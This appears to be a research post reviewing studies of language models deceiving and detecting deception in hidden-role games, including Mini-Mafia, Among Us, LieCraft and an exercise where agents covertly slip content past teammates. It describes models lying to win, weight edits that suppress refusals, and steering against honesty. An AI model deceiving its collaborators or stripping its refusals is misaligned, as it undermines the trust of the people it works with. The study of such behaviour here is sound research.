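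If five crewmates vote between two suspects, and each independently picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Raising one crewmate's accuracy to 70% raises the majority's to 72%, while raising all five to 70% raises it to 84%.

Under these assumptions, equal skill would put the models along a line of slope 2.5 in the plot of deception against detection, because each 20 points of detection rating would go with 50 points of deception rating. A line of slope 1 is therefore the wrong benchmark. Strong models would lie above it and weak models below it, which is roughly the pattern that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso take as evidence that deception is improving faster.

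The spreads fit this explanation fairly well. In the plot, impostors' deception ratings run from roughly 1350 to 1650 and crewmates' detection ratings from roughly 1400 to 1550, so the crewmate range is about half the impostor range, compared with a predicted 40%. The figures are crude because one unusual model can set either end of a range. Taken at face value, they suggest that skill varied at least as much among crewmates as among impostors.

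The missing trend in detection is harder to explain, because dilution should weaken a trend without removing it. If reasoning models were 100 points ahead as impostors and equally skilled in both roles, they would be about 40 points ahead as crewmates. But a 40-point gap would be easy to miss. With nine models in each group and a standard deviation of about 40 points in crewmate ratings, a comparison would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

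It is also unclear how the ratings were calculated. The models' win rates ran from about 35% to 60%. If those are win rates as impostors, the printed formula should put the best and worst models about 180 points apart, but the deception ratings span about 300 points in one plot and 400 in another, so the actual calculation may have differed from the printed one. If it used the average rating of both impostors, for example, it would already correct for teammates. The narrower range among crewmates would then mostly reflect a real difference between the roles rather than dilution.

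Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have released summaries of all 2,054 games, so anyone could check. One way would be to fit

P(impostors win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(b + D − H)/400)),

where D is the average deceptive skill of the two impostors, H is the average honest skill of the five crewmates, and b is the advantage that the rules give the impostors. This would estimate both skills on a common scale with the dilution removed. We could then see whether reasoning models are still further ahead as impostors.

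Even this correction assumes that a team is as strong as the average of its members. That seems reasonable for finishing tasks, since every task counts towards the same total, but it is less clear for discussion. A persuasive crewmate could swing a whole vote, which would give that player more than a fifth of the team's influence, and a careless impostor could expose their partner as well as themselves.

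Dilution can't explain the result for Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, because all the players on each team used the same model. If capability helps in both roles, a difference in general capability doesn't explain it either, because the stronger model should have done better in both. With 200 games per model in each role, chance could account for a gap of up to about ten percentage points. If the gaps were larger than that, the two models have different strengths.

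This contrast is weak evidence about capability. Llama 3.3 is much larger than Phi-4 but scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. By that measure, Phi-4 was both the more capable model and the better crewmate.

### Uniform teams may overstate honest skill

The opposite bias could affect the Mafia result. When one model plays all five villagers, upgrading it improves five players at once, and a majority vote can magnify the improvement. In the example with two suspects, each voter improved by 10 points and the majority improved by 15. The lone mafioso doesn't get this advantage, so the villagers' slope could be steeper even if individual models gained equally at deceiving and at detecting. In practice, villagers often follow each other instead of voting independently, so the real effect is probably smaller than in the example.

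When each team runs on a different model, the mafioso is the only player using its model, and its writing style may also give the villagers a clue. A stronger model might be better at noticing this. Comparing these games with games in which one model plays everyone would help test for this effect.

More recent studies with uniform teams also found large differences on the honest side. Converting a win rate w against average opponents to a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)) puts the results of different studies on roughly the same scale. For the Minecraft games, the table shows the gap between the best and worst win rates among the twelve models. For Spyfall, it shows the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B in the Egyptian food setting.

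| Game | Teams | Gap in deceptive role | Gap in honest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us, text version | Mixed | About 300 | About 150 |
| Among Us in Minecraft | Uniform | 250 | 770 |
| Spyfall | Uniform | 445 | 620 |

The models were further apart in the deceptive role when teams were mixed, and in the honest role when teams were uniform. We would expect this if team composition mattered. The pattern doesn't depend only on Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model in the Minecraft games. Without it, the honest gap in Minecraft is 480, still nearly twice the deceptive gap.

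Differences between the games and models weaken the comparison. It also matters that neither gap in honest play mainly reflects skill at detecting deceivers, since Minecraft crews seem to have won mostly by finishing jobs and formatting failures hurt Llama in Spyfall. A wide gap doesn't have to come from general capability either, as the contrast between GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's Minecraft crews showed.

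A cleaner test would have the same models play the same game in both mixed and uniform teams. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso spent about $2,000 on 2,054 games, or roughly a dollar a game. Playing all 18 models against each other in uniform teams, with eight games for each pairing, would take 2,592 games and cost about $2,500 at similar prices.

A uniform team shows what happens when every overseer switches to a better model, while a mixed team shows how much one better overseer helps when the others stay the same. The mixed team may be closer to what happens when many organisations deploy different models. Finding that one more strong crewmate makes little difference can be important, but it doesn't imply that strong models are poor at detecting deception.

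### Tasks, time limits and votes

Capability can help in different ways in the two games because their rules differ. In this version of Mafia, the villagers can win only by voting out the mafioso, so their rating roughly measures their ability to detect the mafioso and persuade other villagers. In Among Us, the "detection Elo" also reflects wins from finishing tasks and losses from reaching the 50-step limit.

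Doing tasks in the text version of Among Us requires little skill. A sample prompt includes the route to the player's task and a list of every available move, so a player mostly has to choose the next room on the route. A small model can probably do this about as well as a large one, so performance at tasks may plateau early, in the terms used by Engels and colleagues. If tasks decide many games, this would help explain why small models were about as good as frontier models in the crewmate role.

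Impostors have more to plan than honest players. In the sample prompt, an impostor considers where the other players have gone and decides that a room with at least two people is too risky for a kill. It moves through a vent towards a room where it has a fake task, which could serve as an alibi. A model that reasons at length could play the impostor much better without being any better at lying, for example by finding isolated victims, avoiding witnesses or running out the clock.

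Mirakhor found that ratings based on wins did not track how well impostors deceived crewmates. If the same is true of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, the reasoning models' higher "deception Elo" may mostly reflect better planning. The higher rating would still reflect a real advantage in the deceptive role, but it would be weaker evidence that these models have become better at deceiving people.

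The mafioso in Engels and colleagues' game can't gain much from this sort of planning. The game has no map or witnesses, and kills always succeed. The mafioso only chooses whom to kill and then has to survive the conversation. A stronger model can gain mainly by talking well, and the villagers can respond to everything it says. So capability may help impostors more in Among Us and villagers more in Mafia because of what each game requires players to do.

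### Measures of capability and the age of the models

The two studies also measured capability differently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared models by training method, release date and size, while Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings. Release date is a particularly rough measure. Gemma 3 4B came out about a year after Claude 3 Opus, but it is a small model designed to run cheaply.

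An imprecise measure of capability flattens the slopes for both roles by about the same proportion. This can hide a trend, but it can't easily change which role appears to gain more unless the measure's errors are related to one role in particular. Chatbot Arena ratings might have this problem if they partly measure persuasiveness. That would probably steepen the mafioso's slope, because the mafioso has to persuade the others of something false. Engels and colleagues found a steeper slope for villagers, so this bias doesn't obviously explain their result.

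The choice of models may matter more. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 appear in both pools. Engels and colleagues tested mostly older or smaller models, and none comparable to o3 or DeepSeek R1. So both findings could be right if ordinary gains in capability help villagers more and long reasoning helps deceivers more. But longer reasoning doesn't always help deceivers. In Minecraft, GPT-5-mini did worse as an impostor at high reasoning effort.

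The piecewise-linear model offers another way to reconcile the results. Detection might improve quickly among weak models, as they learn to follow a discussion and notice contradictions, and then level off once they use most of the available evidence, while deception might keep improving. Engels and colleagues would then have tested models in the range where villagers improve quickly with capability, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso would have tested many models in the range where villagers have levelled off.

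That explanation does not fit well with the results for the small models in the Among Us pool, which included Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. If detection rises steeply at first, the smallest models should have been clearly worse as crewmates, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found small models comparable to frontier models. Dilution and easy tasks could have hidden the difference, so a plateau remains possible, but these two studies provide no direct evidence of one.

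Both sets of results also describe models well below today's frontier. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has since advanced by more than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the Among Us study. The newer Minecraft games show that some recent models are very effective as crewmates, but not how performance changes with general capability. A slope estimated from the 2025 models may not hold for current ones, particularly if performance in one role plateaus before the other.

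## How much can one model differ from role to role?

In a four-player version of Mafia, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini each won about 35% of their games as the mafioso, the lying role, and a little over 70% as the detective. But as the villager, who has to decide which of the other two to believe, Grok 3 Mini won 84% of its games and Claude Sonnet 4 won 54%, only slightly better than chance.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed the game Mini-Mafia so that each role would test one skill. Their results are the clearest evidence so far that a model can be much better in one role than in another. Whether the results suggest one ability shared across roles or separate abilities depends on which models we include.

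### A game with one decision

Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills a random villager during the night and the detective investigates the mafioso. This leaves three players in the morning. The detective now knows who the mafioso is, but the surviving villager doesn't. The players talk for two rounds in random order, in messages of at most 200 characters, and then vote simultaneously to arrest someone. The town wins if the vote goes against the mafioso, and otherwise the mafioso wins.

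The detective will normally vote for the mafioso and the mafioso for the detective, so the villager decides the game. The mafioso has to deceive the villager, the detective has to reveal what they know and be believed, and the villager has to work out who is lying. Players don't have to cross a map, finish jobs or choose victims. A strong teammate can't make up for a weak villager. A villager who guesses at random should win about half the time.

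### From three assumptions to a formula

Costa and Vicente describe each model with three numbers: m for how well it deceives as the mafioso, d for how well it discloses as the detective, and v for how sensitive it is as the villager. They want to predict p, the probability that the mafioso wins, and they work with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. They make three assumptions:

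- The mafioso's and detective's skills matter only through the difference between them, x = m − d.
- If the mafioso and the detective are equally skilled, the villager votes at random, so p is 50%.
- If the villager has no sensitivity (v = 0), the villager also votes at random.

By the first assumption, logit(p) is some function of v and x. Near zero, a smooth function of two variables is approximately

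a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx².

The second assumption makes this zero for every v when x = 0, so a, b and e must all be zero. The third makes it zero for every x when v = 0, so c and h must be zero too. Only gvx is left. The units of v are arbitrary, so we can choose them to make g equal to 1:

logit(p) = v(m − d).

Suppose the mafioso has m = 0.2 and the detective has d = 1.2, so the gap is −1. With a villager of average sensitivity, v = 1, the mafioso wins 27% of the time. With v = 2 the mafioso wins 12%, and with v = 0.1 the mafioso wins 48%, because that villager hardly responds to the discussion.

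With a much worse detective, at d = −0.3, the gap becomes +0.5. The mafioso then wins 62% of games against the villager with v = 1 and 73% against the villager with v = 2, so the more sensitive villager does worse. This means v measures how strongly a villager follows the more convincing speaker, which is the same as detecting lies only if honest players are usually more convincing than liars. They usually were in these games, as the mafioso won only 35% of them.

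### How well the formula predicts new games

Costa and Vicente tested ten models. In each set of games, they assigned one model to the role under study and used a single model for the other two roles. Five models took turns filling those two roles: DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Mistral 7B. Ten models, three roles and five choices for the other two roles make 150 combinations. Ten of these are duplicates, because when one model plays all three roles, the line-up is the same whichever role is under study. They ran each of the remaining 140 configurations 100 times, for 14,000 games in total.

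To test the formula, they estimated the models' numbers from four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the mafioso's win rate in the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every configuration once. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and actual win rates. The formula scored 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the baseline's 0.0312.

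Costa and Vicente say their baseline always predicts 50%. Based on their raw win counts, that baseline would score about 0.052, while always predicting the average win rate would score about 0.031. So they seem to have compared the formula with a better baseline than the one they describe, and the formula's improvement over a constant 50% is closer to 86%.

A Brier score of 0.0073 corresponds to a typical error of 8.5 percentage points. Luck in 100 games accounts for some of that, and the formula's own error is roughly 7 points. That is good accuracy for a formula that uses only three numbers per model. But every held-out configuration also had one model in at least two roles, so the test doesn't cover games between three different models.

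The formula also fails to match some of the raw counts. When Mistral 7B played both the mafioso and the detective, Grok 3 Mini won 70 of 100 games as the villager and Claude Opus 4.1 won 43. The gap m − d is the same for both villagers, so the formula predicts win rates on the same side of 50% for every villager with a positive v. Judging by its results with the other four pairs, Opus should have won around 60 games. Grok 3 Mini may have used clues other than which speaker was more convincing.

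### Ten models in three roles

The table gives each model's average win rate over the five fixed pairs, in percent, calculated from Costa and Vicente's raw counts. Each figure comes from 500 games, so chance could shift it by about four points either way.

| Model | Deceiving (mafioso) | Detecting (villager) | Disclosing (detective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2 | 71.6 | 72.0 |
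| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6 | 54.4 | 70.8 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4 | 83.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 55.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 56.0 | 22.6 |

Grok 3 Mini was the best detector by 12 points, far more than chance could explain. It also did well in the other two roles, though not exceptionally.

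Claude Sonnet 4 was more uneven across roles, ranking third as a deceiver and last as a detector. In one game, GPT-5 Mini, playing the detective, named the mafioso in its first message and again in its second. Sonnet replied that it was "leaning toward believing" the detective, but then voted to arrest the detective. Costa and Vicente report that its voting accuracy was 50.6%, which is consistent with guessing. They call it the weakest detector, but Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 Mini were all within four points of it. Surprisingly, Sonnet was no better at detection than the small models, even though it is a much stronger model.

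*The Traitors*, an earlier experiment from 2025, found a similar profile in GPT-4o. It compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in a simulation of deception and trust. GPT-4o was better at deceiving but also unusually easy to fool, so *The Traitors* suggests that deception may improve faster than detection. This was a guess based on only three models with ten runs each. Mini-Mafia's results for ten models don't support it as a general rule, since Grok 3 Mini and Sonnet 4 deceived equally well but scored 29 points apart at detection.

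GPT-5 Mini has the highest average as a discloser but is only sixth as a deceiver. Its lead as a discloser depends on which of two inconsistent figures is right. Costa and Vicente's three tables should all show the same result for the games in which GPT-5 Mini played all three roles, but the town has 65 wins in two tables and 72 in the disclosure table. If 65 is right, GPT-5 Mini's average falls to 72.6%, just behind Grok 3 Mini's. The safer conclusion is that five models disclosed about equally well.

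Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, had a disclosure score of 22.6%. In 70% of its games as the detective, it never revealed that it was the detective, while GPT-5 Mini revealed this in the first round in 99.8% of games. Llama's score therefore mostly measures whether it shares the information at all, whereas the strong models' scores measure whether the villager believes them.

### Why the choice of models changes the answer

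The correlations between the columns suggest either a shared ability or specialisation, depending on which models are included. The table shows the correlations for all ten models and for the seven that remain after dropping Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Skills compared | All ten models | Without the three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving and detecting | 0.63 (0.01 to 0.90) | 0.53 (−0.37 to 0.92) |
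| Deceiving and disclosing | 0.76 (0.25 to 0.94) | 0.21 (−0.64 to 0.83) |
| Detecting and disclosing | 0.46 (−0.24 to 0.85) | 0.28 (−0.60 to 0.85) |

Someone looking at the results for all ten models would probably conclude that good deceivers are also good disclosers. If they looked at only the seven stronger models in the same games, they would see almost no relationship and might conclude that the two skills are separate.

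The drop from 0.76 to 0.21 is an example of range restriction. Rearranging the earlier formula for the slope shows why:

r = slope × (spread of disclosing scores / spread of deceiving scores).

Across all ten models, deceiving scores rise by an average of 0.33 points for each extra point of disclosing. The standard deviations are 16.2 for disclosing and 7.0 for deceiving, so the correlation is r = 0.33 × 16.2/7.0 = 0.76. Among the seven stronger models, the slope is almost the same, at 0.30, but the standard deviations are 3.6 for disclosing and 5.1 for deceiving, so r = 0.30 × 3.6/5.1 = 0.21. The correlation is lower because these seven models have such similar disclosing scores that other differences between them obscure the relationship.

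Luck also matters more when scores fall in a narrow range. With 500 games per model, chance would give the disclosing scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. That accounts for a small part of the variation across ten models, but almost a third across the seven.

The drop in the correlation between deceiving and detecting, from 0.63 to 0.53, has a different cause. Removing the small models doesn't narrow the range of detecting scores, because Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini are still near the bottom. Without Sonnet 4, the correlation rises to 0.79 across the other nine models and 0.72 across the other six stronger models. So among the stronger models, much of the evidence that deceiving and detecting scores diverge comes from Sonnet 4.

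Across a wide range of models, deceiving and disclosing seem to improve together as models get better. The correlation within a narrow range is more relevant to choosing between several strong models for a job that needs one of these skills, and there, how well a model deceives is a poor predictor of how well it discloses. Neither correlation shows that general capability causes the relationship, since a small model could fail in every role by losing track of the rules.

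The two honest roles are also no more alike than an honest role and a deceptive one. Detecting and disclosing correlate at 0.46, which is lower than either one's correlation with deceiving. The intervals are too wide to rank the three correlations, but nothing here suggests a single "honest" skill. A mafioso and a detective both have to persuade the villager, so it would make sense for those two roles to have the most in common. In Game Arena, two otherwise decent models are weak as the seer, which also suggests that disclosing is a separate skill.

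### The same role with a different prompt

A model's profile also depends on its instructions. Costa and Vicente usually explain the rules and roles in a prompt of about 800 words. They repeated the deception games with a short prompt that names the players and the game in 12 words and adds only the player's memory and the immediate request. Models' deception scores with the two prompts correlated at 0.5 ± 0.2. When they kept the short prompt but extended the discussion from two rounds to eight, the scores correlated at 0.5 with those from the usual prompt and at 0.6 with those from the short prompt and two rounds.

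A caption in the paper calls these rankings "highly consistent", which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.5. A model's deception score with one prompt predicted its deception score with another no better than its detection score did. The scores from the main experiment are precise enough that luck can't explain much of the disagreement between prompts. Similarly, in the Minecraft tournament, a model's crewmate record with one harness poorly predicted its record with the other.

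The long prompt tells players to make sure their team wins and lists deception among the ways to do so. The short prompt doesn't mention winning or deception. This difference may be important because permission to deceive may help some models more than others.

Speaking order has a smaller effect. A mafioso who spoke last won 41% of games, 6 points above the average, and a detective who spoke last gained 7 points. Because the order was random, it shouldn't favour any model over 500 games. But the effect is as large as most of the differences between the stronger models, so researchers who run only a few games could easily mistake it for skill.

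### Six more games

Mini-Mafia is a very short game, so its profiles might not carry over to other games. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games, six of them with hidden roles. The models range from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, and most are small or old by current standards. All players on a team used the same model, and each model played both sides against every other model.

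Over this wide range, general capability predicts success well. Models' ratings across the six hidden-role games correlate at 0.81 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.90 with those on ToMBench, which tests understanding of what other people know and believe. These ratings, like the overall Spyfall ratings from Wibowo and colleagues, combine both sides, so they can't show which side gains more from capability.

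In some games, models rank quite differently as honest players than as deceptive ones. In Resistance, players take turns proposing teams for missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini had the best honest rating, 1296, but only a middling rating as a spy, 1076. Qwen2.5-3B had the worst honest rating, 603, but was also middling as a spy, at 1050. GPT-5-mini was good at keeping spies off missions when it played on the honest side, where 43% of the teams it proposed included a spy, compared with 79% of teams chosen at random.

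In 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game, a model's ratings on the two sides differed by more than 100 points. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it may seem, for two reasons. First, each model played each side of a game only 27 times. From the usual sampling error for evenly matched players, I estimate that chance could shift the difference by roughly 185 points either way. Second, some games favour one side whoever plays. In Chameleon, where all but one player know a secret word, random play gives the player who doesn't know it a 200-point advantage.

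Votes measure detection more directly. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the models voted for a hidden opponent when playing on the majority side. For Resistance, which has no such vote, it shows the share of proposed teams without a spy. An asterisk marks results that weren't reliably better than chance.

| Game | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Random choice |
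|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 77 | 76 | 65 | 36* | 16* | 39–43 |
| Undercover | 99 | 88 | 75 | 40* | 38* | 33–44 |
| Spyfall | 60 | 64 | 51 | 60 | 31* | 36–39 |
| Chameleon | 82 | 57 | 37 | 6* | 20* | 25 |
| Insider | 27* | 48 | 19* | 44 | 75 | 25 |
| Resistance | 57 | 54 | 20* | 31* | 19* | 18–26 |

Stronger models were usually better at finding their opponents, but not in every game. Gemma3-4B did as well as GPT-5-mini in Spyfall but far worse than chance in Chameleon. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o was reliably better than chance in all six games. So even within the honest role, a model's ability to detect opponents varies from game to game.

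In Undercover, the strongest model had the largest gap between its ratings on the two sides. Four players receive one word and two receive a related word, and nobody knows which group they are in. Ratings ranged from 815 to 1521 on the majority side, but only from 781 to 995 on the minority side. Strong majority teams put at least 90% of their first-round votes on a minority player, which left little time for deception. Minority players also have to work out that they are in the minority before they can hide it, and only GPT-5-mini managed this. In one game, its two players had the word "microscope", heard someone mention an observatory, began describing a telescope, and won.

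### What a role's win rate can hide

A good record on the honest side can result from bad play. In Insider, the players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One of them, the Insider, already knows the word and must secretly steer the group toward it, because everyone loses if nobody finds it. If the group finds the word, the others vote on who the Insider was.

Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, had the best rating in this game. Its questions as an ordinary player were so poor that only 16% of them got a yes, compared with 39% to 71% for the other models. The Insider therefore had to say the word, and in 80% of these games was the only player to guess it. One player then accused the Insider, and the others copied the accusation word for word. When the group found the word, Qwen3-1.7B's teams caught the Insider 76% of the time. GPT-5-mini's teams did so only 26% of the time,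 because they worked out the word together, so finding it didn't reveal who the Insider was. A researcher who saw only the votes would conclude that Qwen3-1.7B was much better at identifying the Insider.

A win rate also depends on the opponents. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against the other models, but 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers, because the same werewolves then faced opponents who were much harder to fool. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o were the only models whose villagers won most of their games against their own werewolves. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that stronger models gain more as villagers than as the mafioso.

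Even a high rate of correct votes may not show that each voter can spot a liar. He et al. replayed the Werewolf games without any discussion. The seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, which is about chance, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games instead of 96%. Giving players time to reason privately instead didn't help. Much of the villagers' success therefore came from sharing information and believing the right person, so a villager's win rate partly measures how well the seer shares what it knows.

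Similar records can also have different causes. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), doctors rarely survived, whichever model played them. GPT-4.1 stopped deceiving anyone after the first day, Llama deceived at a steady rate of 20% to 33%, and DeepSeek's rate varied between 0% and 100% from round to round. Llama's doctor survived none of its ten games, but with so few games, its true survival rate could be as high as 30%.

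Win rates are least reliable for the deceptive side. In Mirakhor's Among Us games, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with the accuracy of its beliefs about the impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with how much it lowered the crewmates' suspicion of it during meetings, and at 0.47 with a combined measure of kills and survival. With 20 models, the confidence interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

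In all 21 models' games against themselves, the crewmates became more suspicious of the impostor during meetings, by an average of 0.5 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without deceiving anyone, but I think this goes too far. Suspicion of a guilty player should rise as the crewmates pool what they saw. An impostor who keeps it from rising further has still deceived them, but would be scored as failing on this measure.

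Mirakhor's harness may also be part of the reason the correlation was only 0.22. It gave every impostor a ready-made alibi and three kinds of lie to choose from, and it rejected statements in which an impostor gave itself away. This kept inept confessions from deciding games, but it also made the models' lies more alike, which is another possible source of range restriction.

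## Could a model lose as a deceiver because it will not deceive?

A werewolf that won't lie loses just as surely as one that lies badly, and a win rate can't tell them apart. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, describes an informal exercise in which twelve AI agents built a computer game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 had to sneak a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed it, each on a second try. Four other models failed:

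- Claude Opus 4.5 added omelettes and couldn't talk its way out of it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat.
- GPT-5.1 made a plan and then forgot to carry it out.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused. It called this ethical, but it also didn't want the others to vote it out of the project. When it got another chance it played along, but it was among the models that got caught.

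The exercise can't be used to estimate rates because the agents had too few turns, and those were unevenly divided. But a scoreboard would count a refusal as a failure, even though a refusal isn't evidence of how well a model can deceive. Sonnet 4.5 had also refused once before it succeeded.

Suppose a model tries to deceive in a share a of its games in a deceptive role. It wins a share s of those games, and a share h of the games in which it refuses, confesses or plays half-heartedly. Its overall win rate is

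W = a × s + (1 − a) × h.

Here s is the model's skill and a is its propensity to deceive, but tournaments usually report only W. If a weak model always tries to deceive and wins 40% of its games, it scores higher than a stronger model that tries in only half its games. The stronger model wins 60% of the games in which it tries and 10% of the rest, which is 35% overall.

Reluctance to deceive that is unrelated to skill weakens the correlation between deceptive and honest win rates, because it adds variation only to the deceptive ones. If it accounted for half of the variation in deceptive win rates, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.5. If the strongest models were also the most reluctant, capability could even seem to make models worse deceivers.

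### The cost of making one model honest

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating this effect in *Four Bridges*. In their game, four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the death room, loses a point. A player alone in a food room scores 2, two players sharing a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. One player knows which room is the death room. The others don't know that anyone has this information, and no player is told to deceive.

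When Qwen3.6-27B was the informed player and Gemma 4 31B played the other three, Qwen deceived in 86% of games and got a food room to itself in 80%. Casey and colleagues then used activation steering to push Qwen's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. At the highest strength, Qwen never deceived and got a room to itself in only 27% of games. A version of Qwen with extra honesty training deceived in 6% and got a room to itself in 37%. Each figure comes from 49 games, so the drops are much too large to be due to chance.

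The Gemma players probably believed Qwen's warnings and, because they responded faster, took the good rooms first. Qwen didn't seem to have become a worse player, since all its room choices registered and none of its actions failed, but Casey and colleagues can't rule out some loss of ability.

Honesty doesn't always hurt a player's results this much. When eight frontier models played the same game against each other, the informed player got a room alone in 91% of games, and honest players did nearly as well as deceptive ones. A werewolf has no comparable honest way to win, so reluctance to deceive should hurt its results more.

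### LieCraft: letting models choose their side

Most hidden-role games assign the deceptive role, so they can't show how readily a model would take it. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players choose their own roles, secretly deciding before each of three missions whether to be a cooperator or a defector. Defectors learn what everyone else chose.

A mission has up to five rounds. In each round, the players pass around a hand of cards and each plays one. Some cards help the mission and others harm it. The game then reveals the played cards in shuffled order, and the players discuss them and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone. A lone defector who gets at least three harmful cards into a full mission and escapes accusation earns a large bonus. Defectors can try to blame bad luck, since even five cooperators playing optimally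 would produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions.

Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions with the same rules and different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games, and the researchers measured three things separately:

- **Propensity** is how often a model chose to defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 5% of missions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, and the other ten models in 11% to 47%.
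- **Skill at deceiving** is how often a model outscored the cooperators when it defected. This ran from roughly 20% to 45%.
- **Detection** is how accurately a model accused others when it cooperated, with more credit when there were fewer defectors to find.

Models that were better at deceiving also tended to be better at detecting deception, although Olson and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. A model's willingness to deceive was a poor guide to its skill. Claude defected least often but was the best at it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most often but less effectively, even though it was the best at accusing defectors.

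Claude's lead as a deceiver is uncertain. At the reported rates, it probably defected only 50 to 70 times, so chance could shift its success rate by more than ten points. About 90% of those defections came from two of the ten stories. A model that defects only when conditions look favourable will also seem more skilful than one that defects almost every time.

The models' overall ratings in LieCraft have a rank correlation of about 0.79 with how often they cooperated. The ratings depend on points, and even the best defectors succeeded less than half the time, so models that defected often may have rated lower because they picked the role that earned fewer points. The correlation therefore doesn't show that more capable models are more honest.

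If a model's reluctance to deceive hides its skill at deception, removing that reluctance should make it more successful. Olson and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of open models to suppress refusals. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. But the edited models were worse at achieving their goals. The editing may have damaged other abilities, so the test isn't decisive, but it gives no sign that refusals were hiding skill at deception.

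### Half-hearted villains

A model can also accept a deceptive role and play it weakly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to act out 800 fictional characters and had a language model deduct points for out-of-character behaviour. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but well-meaning characters and self-serving ones. Deceitfulness was one of the hardest villainous traits to portray.

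In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a guarded exchange in which each character probed the other for weaknesses, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think discourages deceptive language more than it discourages plain aggression.

Villain scores were almost unrelated to Chatbot Arena ratings, with a correlation of about 0.04 across 18 entries. Four entries are versions of Claude, which have high ratings but play villains poorly. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.26. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, partly because the ratings span only 71 points, but the change illustrates how one family of reluctant models could hide a link between capability and deceptive play.

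However, a model that portrays villains unconvincingly can still be good at deceiving other players in a game. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 at portraying villains but had the second-best record as the mafioso in Mini-Mafia.

### Do more capable models deceive less often?

In an early experiment, more capable models were less successful at deceiving other models, a result that reluctance to deceive could produce. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, had four models write misleading explanations about answers to multiple-choice questions, then counted how often an explanation made another model abandon a correct judgement. The correlation between a writer's capability and how often it misled the reader was −0.87.

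Heitkoetter and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5, the most capable of their four models, was refusing to deceive. They labelled 480 explanations by hand and found that it had declined to argue for the false conclusion 15.8% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for the three Llama 2 models. When they removed these refusals, the correlation shrank to −0.46 ± 0.26.

Refusals at these rates can easily change the ranking of models that are otherwise similar. Suppose completed arguments misled readers 80% of the time and refusals never did. GPT-3.5 would score 67%, and a model that refused 5% of the time would score 76%, even though they argued equally well.

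Some of GPT-3.5's refusals may have come from recognizing an error rather than from unwillingness to deceive. The prompt presented the false conclusion as already proven and asked only for an explanation, so a more knowledgeable model might have refused because it recognized that the conclusion was wrong. The experiment tested only four models, three of them from one family, so it is better evidence that refusals can distort a correlation than that capable models deceive less.

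Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, found that models that reasoned better adapted their deception more to incentives. They gave 18 models simple games in which the model chose one of two options and sent the other player a message. The model could gain by misstating its choice in one game, but this was less useful in the comparison games, for example because the other player had already chosen. Taylor and Bergen measured how much more often each model misstated its choice when this could help it.

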